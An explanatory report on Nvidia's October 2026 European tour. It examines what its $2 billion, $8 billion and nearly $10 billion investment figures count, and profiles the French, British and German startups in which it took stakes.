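# Nvidia's October 2026 announcement of a further $2 billion in European AI investments

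## What Huang announced in Paris, and the tour that followed

On 13 October 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, told an audience in Paris that Nvidia would announce $2 billion of new investments in Europe within a week. The company said it had already invested about $8 billion there over the past year. Over the following days Huang travelled through Europe, named startups in which Nvidia was buying shares, and promised computing time to British researchers. He gave a keynote speech in Berlin on 21 October.

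### Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to draw video-game images, which requires repeating the same simple arithmetic for millions of points on a screen. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, while a GPU does thousands of small calculations at once. This also suits AI models, which are huge collections of numbers called parameters or weights. To train a model, a developer runs data through it, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts each number slightly, and repeats the process many times. Nearly all of this work, like the work of answering users after training, is multiplication and addition that a GPU can do in parallel.

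The industry calls this capacity "compute" and usually counts it in GPU-hours, one GPU working for one hour. Mistral AI, a French developer in which Nvidia has invested, trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (Dina, 2026). Running that many GPUs for a day uses 96,000 GPU-hours. Most young companies cannot buy hardware on this scale, so they rent it.

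They rent it mainly from two kinds of company. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud businesses, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave in the United States and Nscale in Britain, are newer firms that rent out GPUs, often bought with borrowed money. Some hyperscalers also design chips that compete with Nvidia's, including Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nolan (2026), who interviewed Huang in London, reported in *Nvidia’s European spending spree is about much more than Europe* that American hyperscalers still account for roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Nvidia therefore depends heavily on a few buyers, some of which want to reduce their reliance on it.

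Nvidia can also look to governments for customers. "Sovereign AI" is the idea that a country should control its own AI infrastructure, data and models instead of depending on foreign technology companies. Nvidia's revenue from sovereign AI tripled to more than $30 billion in its last fiscal year, according to Nolan. Huang uses the term "AI factories" for the data centres that such customers build to train and run AI.

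Dina put Nvidia's market value in October 2026 at about $5.7 trillion, roughly eight times the July value of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines and Europe's most valuable listed company. Nvidia had also become one of the biggest investors in AI. It committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, including $30 billion for OpenAI in February. At that pace, it would commit the $2 billion announced in Paris, a large sum for European startups, in about six days.

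### The Paris event

Huang spoke on Tuesday 13 October to a hand-picked group of French technology executives and government representatives, according to FrenchWeb's *Jensen Huang en tournée en Europe* (2026). He told them, "This is the beginning of AI in Europe" (printed in French as "C'est le début de l'IA en Europe").

Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* gives the fullest plain account of the figures. It reports that Nvidia planned to announce $2 billion in new European investments "within the next week", on top of the $8 billion of the past year. Dina's report says "within a week" and credits the $8 billion to a Bloomberg report. Both phrases are the reporters' paraphrase, not direct quotations from Huang. Both accounts do quote him as saying "Europe needs to get in the race." He was arguing that AI could bring economic growth and that companies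 could develop it safely, and he rejected calls to slow down.

Huang also named four French companies that would receive money from Nvidia:

- Doctolib, which provides digital healthcare services
- Genesis AI, which works on robotics
- Pigment, which sells business-planning software
- Entalpic, which uses AI to develop new materials

A story from the Russian broadcaster RT, republished in Chinese as 凤凰网's *马克龙会见黄仁勋，英伟达将投资四家法国初创公司* (2026), describes these as minority stakes, meaning shares that make the buyer a part-owner without giving it control. RT is not an ideal source on company law, but the description fits Nvidia's purchases in London, which Nolan also called minority stakes.

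Huang's pitch in Paris relied on what he usually calls open-source models, though "open-weight" is the more exact term. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run it on their own machines and adapt it, even if the developer keeps the training data private. These models still need GPUs, but Huang presented them as cheaper to use, easier to adapt to different languages, and a way for Europe to narrow the gap with the United States.

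That day Huang also met President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace, where they discussed investment, open models and AI safety, according to FrenchWeb. Macron later wrote on social media that Nvidia would also support a Franco-German initiative on open research in Europe.

Huang promised that announcements would follow, but he did not list deals adding up to $2 billion. Nor did he launch a fund; the reports from Paris mention no pool of capital, manager or rules about who can get the money. They also give no amounts for the four French companies, and leave unclear whether the four count towards the new total or are separate from it.

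The deadline also applied to the announcements. Hürriyet Daily News and Dina both write that Nvidia would "announce" the investments within a week, and Nolan writes that it would "unveil" them. A company can announce a deal and pay for it over several years, or sign a preliminary agreement and never complete it. So even if Nvidia met the deadline, the $2 billion might not have reached anyone in Europe by the end of October.

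The timetable is slightly unclear. Seven days from 13 October is 20 October, the opening day of GTC Berlin, the Nvidia conference that ran until 22 October. Dina guessed that Huang would make the announcements in Berlin and placed the conference inside the promised week. On a strict count, only the first day falls within the seven days, and the keynote came a day late. If Huang meant the calendar week beginning on Monday 19 October, the whole conference fits. Without a transcript of his original sentence, it is impossible to tell which he meant, but a day's difference matters much less than what the deals were.

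### London, Stockholm and Dublin

Accounts of the route differ slightly. Hürriyet Daily News and Dina, both writing at the start of the tour, list London and Berlin as the stops after Paris. FrenchWeb adds Stockholm. Only Huang's summary at the end of the tour mentions Dublin.

The London announcement came first. By mid-morning there on 14 October, two outlets had reported that Nvidia would give British researchers computing time worth $250 million (Tech.eu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation*; The News International, 2026, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*). The pledge runs at $50 million a year for five years and supports university work on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It involves no purchase of shares.

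Huang also announced minority stakes in five British startups: Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) named them early on 15 October. That timing fits a London event on the 14th, although Nolan's account of the event says only that Huang was in the city "this week".

Huang stood on a stage in a converted church, before technology executives, venture capitalists, Nvidia employees and British politicians, and shouted "I am giving you money!" three times, like Oprah Winfrey handing out presents to a studio audience. He spotted Josh Payne, the chief executive of Nscale, in the crowd and told him that Payne and the company had been a "zero" before Huang invested in them and helped them recruit a board. Nscale was by then preparing to list its shares at a valuation of up to $35 billion.

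Huang made a similar joke in Paris. With a glass of whisky in hand, he called himself "the biggest VC in Europe", according to *Nvidia's global power play* (Basu, 2026), which links the scene to a report in Le Monde. A VC, or venture capitalist, buys shares in young companies hoping that a few will become very valuable. Nvidia now does the same on a grand scale, but unlike an ordinary VC, it also sells its startups the most expensive thing they need. The two remarks show how Huang wanted the tour to look, with Nvidia as Europe's benefactor and the recipients in the audience, but they are not evidence of how much money changed hands.

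The London programme also included deployments, which are easy to confuse with gifts or investments when a speaker announces them from the same stage. In a deployment, a customer installs Nvidia equipment and pays Nvidia for it, whereas in a gift or investment the money comes from Nvidia.

Huang then visited Stockholm, where he unveiled a supercomputer backed by leading figures in Swedish industry and compared Nvidia's technology to a "time machine" that could squeeze years of scientific research into days. Also in Sweden, Nvidia launched an AI hub with a foundation set up by a co-founder of the payments company Klarna. Basu gives no date for the visit but places it between the stops in Britain and Germany, and FrenchWeb still listed it as upcoming on the morning of 14 October.

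Huang named Dublin in the Berlin keynote as one of the cities where Nvidia had held events over the previous week, after Paris, London and Stockholm. *黄仁勋：英伟达已向欧洲科技生态投入近100亿美元*, a short Chinese news flash from 钛媒体, reports this but gives no date for the Dublin stop and mentions no deal that came out of it.

### Germany and the Berlin keynote

On Monday 19 October, Huang raised European regulation with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," Huang said, and he asked that Germany and the industry be given a chance. Basu, writing on Wednesday 21 October, gives the day only as "Monday", which must be the 19th.

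The keynote followed on the 21st, as a photograph caption in Noovo Info's *Dangers de l'IA* (2026) confirms. In the accompanying story, from the news agency AFP, Huang pleads for "responsible optimism" and dismisses talk of the end of human civilisation as an invention. Nvidia's product news was about AI factories and included a design for modular computing pods that customers can install quickly. The company also offered a "full-stack" package for sovereign AI, which combines its chips with a new family of open-weight models so that a government could get most of what it needs from one supplier.

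Huang also gave a new total in Berlin, eight days after the Paris event. Nvidia had put nearly $10 billion into Europe's technology ecosystem, 钛媒体 reported, and was working with more than 12,000 partners there. That is close to the sum of the two Paris figures, $8 billion already invested and $2 billion still to be announced, so Huang was apparently describing both as already invested.

The tour followed a pattern that Huang had already used elsewhere. FrenchWeb calls it industrial diplomacy, in which Nvidia starts from something a government already wants, brings in local partners, and offers its technology as the way to get it. In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced up to 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure over five years, with 18,000 GPUs in the first phase. That October Nvidia announced plans for more than 260,000 GPUs in South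 Korea, with the government and companies including Samsung and Hyundai. FrenchWeb points out that these were plans for future installations, and Nvidia had not yet delivered all the chips. The European announcement was also about future plans, but the $2 billion was supposed to be Nvidia's own investment, whereas the Saudi and Korean figures described equipment for customers.

On 12 November, three weeks after the Berlin keynote, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent successor. In its statement, the company said it expected its operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption, but it did not mention the European investments.

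## What the $2 billion, $8 billion and $10 billion figures count

Nvidia does not appear to have published a breakdown of any of these totals. They come from remarks Huang made on the tour, which reporters worded slightly differently. Lecourrier.vn's *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d'IA* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, says he gave the Paris figures in a conversation with journalists. It reports that Nvidia had invested "at least" $8 billion in Europe last year and expected to spend another $2 billion this year. The English-language accounts say that the $8 billion covers "the past year" and that Nvidia would announce the $2 billion within a week.

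These versions describe different promises. A plan to spend $2 billion "this year" runs until 31 December, while a plan to announce that spending ended around the time of the Berlin conference. The deals included in the $8 billion also depend on which period Huang meant. Nvidia made several large British and French commitments in September 2025, which count if he meant the calendar year 2025 but came a few weeks too early if he meant the twelve months before he spoke.

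The twelve-month reading is more likely. In Berlin, Huang said that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion "in the past year", according to trend.at's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026), which quotes him in German. The company's accounts also make the calendar-year reading somewhat unlikely. NVIDIA (2026) reported in its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July 2026 that it had spent only $1.2 billion on shares worldwide in the six months to late July 2025. To reach $8 billion in Europe alone in 2025, it would have had to spend nearly all of it in the last five months of the year. That is possible, since Nvidia's holdings were growing very fast by then, but Europe would have accounted for a surprisingly large part of the total.

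### Four things called investment

Headlines use "investment" for at least four different transactions, and the money moves differently in each.

If Nvidia buys new shares issued by a company, the company receives the cash and can spend it on staff, research or GPUs. Doctolib's chief executive, Stanislas Niox-Château, told AFP that the company would use Nvidia's capital to hire faster and speed up work on its own AI models. If Nvidia instead buys existing shares from an earlier investor, the cash goes to that investor rather than to the company.

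Nvidia can also buy a whole company. The money goes to that company's shareholders, who may live anywhere, and Nvidia then decides how much to spend on the business.

A compute donation gives the recipient computing time instead of cash. Nvidia provides or pays for the time and states its value, which depends partly on the price Nvidia puts on a GPU-hour. The $250 million promised to British researchers is a compute donation.

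Finally, in deployments, the customer pays Nvidia. Politicians often welcome these as investment in their country, which is reasonable because the customer is paying for a data centre there.

Nvidia's earlier announcements in Paris mostly covered deployments of its hardware. On 11 June 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that European companies would install Blackwell systems with a total capacity of more than 3,000 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). In France, Mistral would build a cloud service on 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems. Nebius and Nscale planned to install 14,000 Blackwell GPUs in Britain. Telecoms companies including Orange, Swisscom and Telefónica were also building or testing services on Nvidia hardware.

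Nvidia described the June 2025 plans in chips and exaflops and did not say how much of its own money it would spend. Some parts probably did cost it money, since it was building a 10,000-GPU "industrial AI cloud" for German manufacturers with partners and opening or expanding research and training centres in six countries. But a total for the plans would mostly count Nvidia's sales rather than its investment in Europe.

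### What the totals probably include

Share purchases almost certainly make up the main part of the totals. Huang talked about the investments as a venture investor would, and nearly all the deals he named on tour were stakes in startups. He told journalists in Paris that Nvidia had invested immensely in "every layer" of Europe's AI infrastructure, which suggests that the $8 billion covers cloud companies and model developers as well as startups like those he introduced that week.

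He probably left out equipment sales. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from sovereign AI alone was more than $30 billion in its last fiscal year, and European cloud and telecoms companies buy its chips too. A European total that included equipment sales should have been well above $8 billion.

It is less clear whether the $2 billion includes the compute donation. Huang promised the donation the same week Nvidia was supposed to announce the $2 billion, and at full value it would make up an eighth of that sum. The $2 billion could also include Nvidia's spending on its own European offices, laboratories and data centres. A company could reasonably call that investment, and "every layer" of infrastructure is vague enough to cover it.

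The strangest case is Hugging Face, a French-American company whose website is the main place where developers share open models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12,930,300,000. (The odd price is apparently a joke. In Unicode, the standard that gives every text character a number, the hugging-face emoji is number 129303.)

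Three French founders started Hugging Face, and AFP mentions Nvidia's purchase of it alongside the Doctolib stake as part of the same expansion. But the price is larger than the whole "nearly $10 billion", so Huang cannot have included it in full. He may have left it out because he treated Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, as American, because he was counting only minority stakes, or because the deal was unfinished. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of Nvidia's results filing of 17 November, still lists the deal as an agreement to acquire the company. If Nvidia did count it as European, the total would be nearly $23 billion, and Hugging Face would make up more than half.

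### The commitments that can be traced

The table shows Nvidia's main European commitments since September 2025. It leaves out many smaller funding rounds in which Nvidia took part without disclosing its share.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Whose money | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Mistral AI (France) | €1.7 billion | Whole round; ASML put in €1.3 billion | Investment, Nvidia's share undisclosed |
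| September 2025 | British AI startups | £2 billion, about $2.7 billion | Nvidia's | Pledge |
| September 2025 | Nscale (Britain) | £500 million, about $680 million | Nvidia's | Planned share purchase |
| September 2025 | Wayve (Britain) | $500 million | Nvidia's | Letter of intent |
| October 2025 | Nokia (Finland) | $1 billion | Nvidia's | Agreed share purchase |
| March 2026 | Nebius (Netherlands) | $2 billion | Nvidia's | Agreed share purchase |
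| By October 2026 | Mistral AI (France) | €3 billion | Whole round | Nvidia's share, if any, not stated |
| September 2026 | Hugging Face (France and US) | $12.9 billion | Nvidia's | Agreed purchase of the company |
| 13 October 2026 | Four French startups | Undisclosed | Nvidia's | Minority stakes |
| 14 October 2026 | British researchers | $250 million over five years | Nvidia's | Pledge of compute |
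| Mid-October 2026 | Five British startups | Not stated | Nvidia's | Minority stakes |
| 20 October 2026 | Four German startups | Not stated | Nvidia's | Share purchases |

Crediting Nvidia with the full value of both Mistral funding rounds would add more than $5 billion to its European spending, though most of that money came from other investors. ASML provided €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025, so Nvidia and all the other investors together put in no more than €400 million. Dina gives the later round, also a total for all investors, as €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, and calls it the largest that any European tech company has raised.

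The Hugging Face purchase is too large to fit in the total. Of the other entries, two fall within the twelve months before the Paris event and give a clear amount for Nvidia alone: $1 billion for Nokia, the telecoms equipment maker, and $2 billion for Nebius, a neocloud. On 20 October, Huang told the Invest in Germany Summit in Berlin that Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in Germany over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026). Neither Nokia nor Nebius is German, so the three sums should not overlap. They add up to nearly $4 billion, a little over $4 billion short of the $8 billion figure Huang gave in Paris.

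The size of that gap depends on debatable choices about what to count. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, but its shares trade in New York and it runs data centres in the United States as well. Excluding Nebius widens the gap to more than $6 billion. The German figure may also include the four stakes that Nvidia announced that same day, which would belong to the new $2 billion instead.

The gap shrinks if the "past year" goes back to September 2025. Nscale and Wayve would then add about $1.2 billion, assuming Nvidia completed both deals at the amounts it announced, leaving a gap of about $3 billion. Counting the entire £2 billion pledge instead of these two deals would bring the gap below $1.5 billion, but would include money Nvidia had promised but may not have spent.

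Outsiders can trace only about half of the $8 billion, but the total is plausible. Nvidia often joins a funding round without saying how much it put in. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA* names Alice & Bob, Gradium and Scintil Photonics as earlier French holdings. Trend.at adds the German companies Neura Robotics and Black Forest Labs, which Huang's German figure may already cover. A large undisclosed share in Mistral's latest round, plus a dozen smaller stakes, could account for much of the untraced $4 billion.

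### Pledged, agreed and paid

The £2 billion pledge and all the totals raise the question of whether to count money in the year Nvidia promises it or the year Nvidia pays it.

If Huang counts pledges when Nvidia makes them, the British £2 billion belongs to September 2025, and later purchases under that pledge should not count again. If he counts payments, the pledge itself adds nothing, and each stake enters the total when Nvidia buys it. Either method avoids double counting, but mixing them could count the same money twice if Nvidia bought its five new British stakes with money it pledged in 2025. Neither Huang's remarks nor the reports of the London event show whether it did.

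Nvidia reports investment commitments separately from payments in its accounts. On 26 July 2026, it had outstanding commitments to buy $25 billion of shares worldwide. It expected to pay $18 billion of this by the end of its fiscal year in January 2027 and the other $7 billion over the following three years. The commitments were to AI model developers, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private businesses, and were "subject to certain contingencies".

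Huang's European figures make this distinction unclear. Two days after he described $2 billion as still to come, Le Monde Informatique reported Nvidia's statement that it had devoted nearly $10 billion to Europe's technology ecosystem. The German stakes became public five days after that report, and Huang used the same figure in his keynote the next day.

Nvidia therefore appears to have added the $2 billion to its total before it finished announcing the deals. The earlier figure could also have been above $8 billion, since AFP wrote "at least", but it would be quite a coincidence if the excess were almost $2 billion.

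### Nearly $10 billion and 14 startups

After giving the nearly $10 billion figure, which covers a year of spending, Huang said in his Berlin keynote that Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 startups in the last week alone. Trend.at reports both numbers correctly in the body of its story, which comes from the Austrian news agency APA, but the summary on the same page wrongly says that Nvidia put $10 billion into the 14 startups.

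The 14 stakes cannot add up to $10 billion, because they would then average about $714 million each. That would buy more than a sixth of Doctolib, an established company with 50 million users that was valued at €3.6 billion in the spring, and most of the other startups are much younger. Nvidia is taking a minority stake in Doctolib without a board seat, which sounds like a smaller purchase. If the 14 stakes made up the whole of the promised $2 billion, they would average about $143 million, or roughly 4% of Doctolib. That is much more plausible, though the companies vary widely in size.

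Other outlets presented the $10 billion as future spending. Pires (2026), in *Nvidia investe nove mil milhões na Europa e apoia quatro startups alemãs*, wrote on 20 October that Nvidia "will invest" $10 billion in Europe. Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) calls the sum a "pledge" in its full headline, and EconoTimes described it as a commitment. Basu's phrase, "roughly $10 billion in investments in Europe", was closer to Huang's meaning. A reader who combined the Paris reports with the later headlines could easily conclude that Nvidia had spent $8 billion and was now promising $10 billion more, when the new money was only $2 billion.

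Nvidia does not appear to have itemised that $2 billion either. AFP and Le Monde Informatique both report that it disclosed no amounts for the four French companies, and EconoTimes found none for the four German ones: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. With the five British startups, that makes 13 companies, one short of Huang's 14. The fourteenth may belong to another stop on the tour. Without the amounts, nobody outside Nvidia and the companies involved can check whether the week's deals came to $2 billion or whether Huang's figure also includes the British compute.

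### Europe's share of Nvidia's investments

Even the largest of these totals is modest compared with Nvidia's investments elsewhere. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) put the company's worldwide shareholdings at $99 billion, a fourteenfold rise in a year, with about half in private companies. The August filing supports this, showing that on 26 July Nvidia held $47.7 billion of shares and related securities in public companies and $51.2 billion of investments that do not trade on a market, mostly stakes in private companies.

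The $99 billion is what the holdings were worth, and Nvidia did not spend that much to get them. At the end of January 2026 they stood at about $40 billion. Over the next six months Nvidia paid $42.4 billion for shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded $23.7 billion of gains as its investments rose in value. Starting from $40 billion, that gives

$40.0 + 42.4 − 7.2 + 23.7 = 98.9$ billion dollars.

Huang's European figures are presumably money invested, so the $42.4 billion is a better comparison than the $99 billion. The $42.4 billion also roughly matches the more than $40 billion of commitments from the first four months of 2026, although commitments may be paid in a different period. The $30 billion for OpenAI alone was about three times what Huang said Nvidia had put into all of Europe in a year.

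Nvidia's November results run to 25 October, four days after the Berlin keynote. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia's share purchases had grown nearly twelvefold in a year and almost matched its spending on buybacks of its own stock. Her $58.1 billion figure probably covers the same kind of payment as the $42.4 billion in the August accounts. If so, Nvidia spent about $15.7 billion on shares in the three months that included the European tour. Even if it had paid the full $2 billion for European shares by 25 October, that would have been only about an eighth of the quarter's purchases.

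The holdings had reached $109.7 billion by that date, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). Europe's share of this is unknown. If Nvidia spent all of the nearly $10 billion on shares during the nine months covered by Osmonbekov's $58.1 billion figure, it would be about a sixth of the company's purchases. The real share is probably lower, because the year covered by Huang's total began earlier and the total may include spending on things other than shares.

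Nvidia can afford the promise. It reported a net profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter, and at that rate it earns $2 billion in less than three days and $10 billion in about two weeks. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress, presenting the results as interim chief executive, told analysts it was "business as usual at Nvidia". She also raised the company's forecast for revenue growth in the next fiscal year from 70% to 75%.

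Any payments Nvidia made for the October stakes after October 25 will first appear in its accounts for the quarter ending in January 2027. Those accounts may not show how much went to Europe. In its August filing, Nvidia grouped its shareholdings into public and private companies and its outstanding commitments by the year payment was due, but it did not break down either by country.

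## The companies Nvidia bought into

Huang counted 14 startups when he was in Berlin, but only 13 have been named publicly. The other may be Swedish or Irish, since he also stopped in Stockholm and Dublin, but no named investment came out of either visit. Nvidia's own publicity is little help in identifying it. *From Earth to Orbit, France’s Ecosystem Delivers Agentic Computing at Scale* (Ives, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog for the Paris visit, names about 20 organisations that work with the company's products but none of the four French startups.

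Nvidia also joined 14 European funding rounds in all of 2025, double its 2024 figure, according to Butcher (2026) in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*. Huang therefore announced about a year's worth of European stakes in a little over a week. These stakes account for only part of the nearly $10 billion, which he said in Berlin was for startups and "partners", as McHugh (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*.

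### New stakes, old holdings and missing prices

Some coverage mixes the October stakes with shares Nvidia already owned. Trend.at, for example, lists four German holdings together, but only Agile Robots and Reflex Aerospace were new in October. Neura Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models, were older holdings. Agile Robots is easy to mistake for an older holding because it was already a business partner. At a Paris conference in June 2025, Nvidia named it and Neura among the European robot makers launching systems that run on Nvidia's technology.

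In Britain, Butcher lists Basecamp Research, Ineffable Intelligence, Synthesia and Wayve as existing holdings, so none of them belongs in Huang's 14.

Butcher (2026) wrote in *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups* that "astronomical amounts" were circulating at the time of the London event, but Nvidia confirmed none of them. If the 14 companies made up the whole $2 billion, they would average $143 million each. Hiverge started with $5 million and Entalpic with €8.5 million, so Nvidia seems unlikely to have paid that much for a minority stake in either, and a few big deals would have to account for most of the money.

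Most of the purchases also appear to have been incomplete when Huang announced them. Tech.eu wrote that Nvidia was "planning" the five British investments, and Le Monde Informatique wrote that it was due to become a shareholder in Doctolib. On the morning of 20 October, hartpunkt's *NVIDIA investiert in deutsches Start-up Reflex Aerospace* (2026) also described the Reflex stake as planned. A day later, trend.at wrote that Nvidia held shares in Reflex, but this may be looser wording.

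The last column of this table gives an earlier funding round, total or valuation for each company. Some may have raised more since.

| Company | Main base | Product | Earlier funding or valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctolib | Paris | Appointment booking and software for doctors | Valuation of €5.8 billion in 2022 and €3.6 billion in April 2026 |
| Pigment | Paris | Business-planning software | $145 million round in 2024 |
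| Genesis AI | Paris and California | General-purpose robots and the models that control them | $105 million round in 2025 |
| Entalpic | Paris | AI for designing materials | €8.5 million round in 2024 |
| Boltz | London or Boston | AI for designing drugs | $28 million round in January 2026 |
| Foresight | London | Software for managing data-centre construction | $25 million round in March 2026 |
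| Hiverge | Cambridge | AI that searches for better algorithms | $5 million first round |
| Prima Mente | London | AI models for brain disease | Backing from Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, amount unclear |
| Riverlane | Cambridge | Error correction for quantum computers | $125 million in total, valuation above $400 million in 2024 |
| Agile Robots | Munich | Robots for factories, logistics and healthcare | $220 million round in 2021 |
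| Avelios Medical | Munich | Hospital software | €30 million round in 2025 |
| Mirelo | Berlin | AI-generated sound for video | $41 million round in 2025 |
| Reflex Aerospace | Berlin | Satellites | €50 million round in 2025 |

According to the subheading of Butcher's analysis, the British and French companies already had under $200 million in funding between them. That figure cannot include the French companies, because Pigment and Genesis AI raised $250 million in just the two rounds shown here. It does fit Riverlane, Foresight, Boltz and Hiverge, whose announced funding totals about $188 million.

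### Doctolib and its falling valuation

Doctolib is the best known of the 13. It started in 2013 and lets patients book medical appointments online, and it sells doctors the software to run their practices. It is now developing a personal health assistant for patients and others to help medical staff with paperwork and clinical tasks. Le Monde Informatique reports that the assistants for staff are among Doctolib's priorities for 2027 and 2028. Doctolib plans to train its models with Nvidia's processors and software while keeping control of the models and its data.

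Nvidia may have paid much less for its stake in Doctolib than it would have four years earlier. Doctolib raised money in March 2022 at a valuation of €5.8 billion. A secondary sale in April 2026 valued it at €3.6 billion, 38% less.

In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder, such as an early investor or an employee, sells shares to someone else, so the company receives no money. The valuation implied by the sale is the share price multiplied by the total number of shares. If 1% of Doctolib sells for €36 million, the company is valued at €3.6 billion, even though nobody has offered to buy the other 99%.

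Some shareholders were willing to sell in April at well below the 2022 price, which is a bad sign for anyone who bought at the top. But the sale does not show that Doctolib's business had shrunk by 38%, or at all. The 2022 valuation came at the end of a boom in technology shares, when low interest rates had made investors willing to pay a lot for distant profits. Sellers who want cash quickly may also accept a discount.

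The two prices may not be for the same kind of share. Investors in a funding round usually get preferred shares, which let them get their money back first if the company is later sold cheaply. Founders and employees usually hold ordinary shares, which lack this protection and are worth less. If the April sellers held ordinary shares, comparing the two valuations exaggerates the fall.

Nor does the sale reveal what Nvidia agreed to pay. An investor who buys new shares adds cash to the company, so its percentage is the money it puts in divided by the old valuation plus that money. At the April valuation, €100 million would buy

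$100 / (3{,}600 + 100) = 2.7\%$

of Doctolib, compared with 1.7% at the 2022 valuation. Nvidia could have agreed to either price or to something in between, and a large strategic investor sometimes pays more than the last seller received.

### The other French companies

Pigment sells business-planning software. A company enters its sales, staffing, spending and operations figures, and the software forecasts its results and lets managers compare scenarios, such as hiring 50 people now or waiting until spring. 金融界's *力推开源AI！黄仁勋欧洲行敲定20亿美元投资* (2026) describes the software as AI-driven, but it is unclear whether Pigment uses Nvidia technology or, if so, how. Of the 13 companies, it has one of the least obvious connections to chips.

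Genesis AI, a robotics company, has a much more obvious connection. An ordinary factory robot repeats movements an engineer has programmed, so it may miss a box that someone has moved. A robot foundation model is meant to replace this task-by-task programming. Developers train one large model on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot, to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into the right arm and finger movements. They hope it will then be able to handle cups and sinks it has never seen.

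The main obstacle is a lack of data. Language models learned from text already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of recordings that show what a robot's motors did and what happened next. Developers have to collect them, often by having people guide robots by hand, which is slow. They can also train robots in simulation, where a GPU can run thousands of virtual robots at once without damaging anything real. But simulated friction and soft objects never behave quite like the real ones, so a robot that folds shirts perfectly in simulation may still fail to fold a real shirt.

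According to 金融界, Genesis AI develops foundation models, data-collection systems, simulation infrastructure and robots. Simulation and training require a lot of GPU computing, and a finished robot also needs an onboard chip to run its model.

Entalpic applies AI to chemistry and materials. Whether a material conducts electricity, speeds up a reaction or sticks to another surface depends on how its atoms are arranged and how they share electrons. Scientists can calculate these properties from quantum physics, usually with a method called density functional theory. In standard versions, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as long. Studying a few hundred atoms may be manageable, but testing a million candidate materials this way is impractical.

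To save time, researchers run the slow calculation on many small examples and train a neural network to predict the results from the positions of the atoms. The network can then estimate the forces on atoms in a new material far more quickly. Researchers use it to discard most candidates, then run the slow calculation on the rest and make only the best few in a laboratory. These later checks are essential because the network can be badly wrong about materials unlike those in its training data.

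According to 金融界, Entalpic is particularly strong in surfaces and interfaces for semiconductor manufacturing and future electronics. Chips consist of many extremely thin layers, and their performance depends heavily on what happens where two layers meet. Nvidia could benefit both as a seller of GPUs for the calculations and as a designer of chips that need better materials. It already has chemistry tools for such work, called ALCHEMI, and Ives reports that the cosmetics company L'Oréal is adding them to its research. It is unclear whether Entalpic uses them too.

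### The five London announcements

Riverlane works in quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. This lets it solve some problems much faster than any ordinary computer can. But heat, stray electric fields and imperfect controls easily disturb qubits. A good machine might make an error in about one operation in a thousand, while many useful calculations need billions of operations.

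Ordinary computers deal with errors by storing extra copies. Suppose a machine stores one bit as three, writing 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and each bit has a probability *p* of flipping. If one bit flips, the other two outvote it. The stored value is wrong only if at least two of them flip, which has a probability of

$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$

If *p* is 1%, this is about 0.03%, so using three bits has made errors more than 30 times rarer.

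Quantum computers use extra qubits to check whether neighbouring qubits match, because measuring those qubits directly would destroy the combination they hold. In the three-bit example, if the first and second differ but the second and third match, the first has probably flipped, and the machine can correct it without measuring whether the stored value was 0 or 1. Qubits also suffer a second type of error that ordinary bits do not have, so a practical code may need hundreds of physical qubits to make one reliable qubit.

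These checks produce a constant stream of results, and a program called a decoder has to work out which errors most likely caused them. Riverlane specialises in decoders. They must be fast because some quantum computers produce a new set of results about every millionth of a second, and a decoder that falls behind never catches up. They also rely on estimates of how often each part of the machine fails. Those rates drift, so decoders need recalibrating, and Butcher reports that Riverlane has shown how GPUs can speed this up.

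Foresight makes software that predicts and manages delays in large construction projects, especially data centres. Google and Compass Datacenters are customers, and the company says one in five data-centre owners uses its platform. Its total funding is about $30.5 million according to public announcements, or $41 million according to the database PitchBook.

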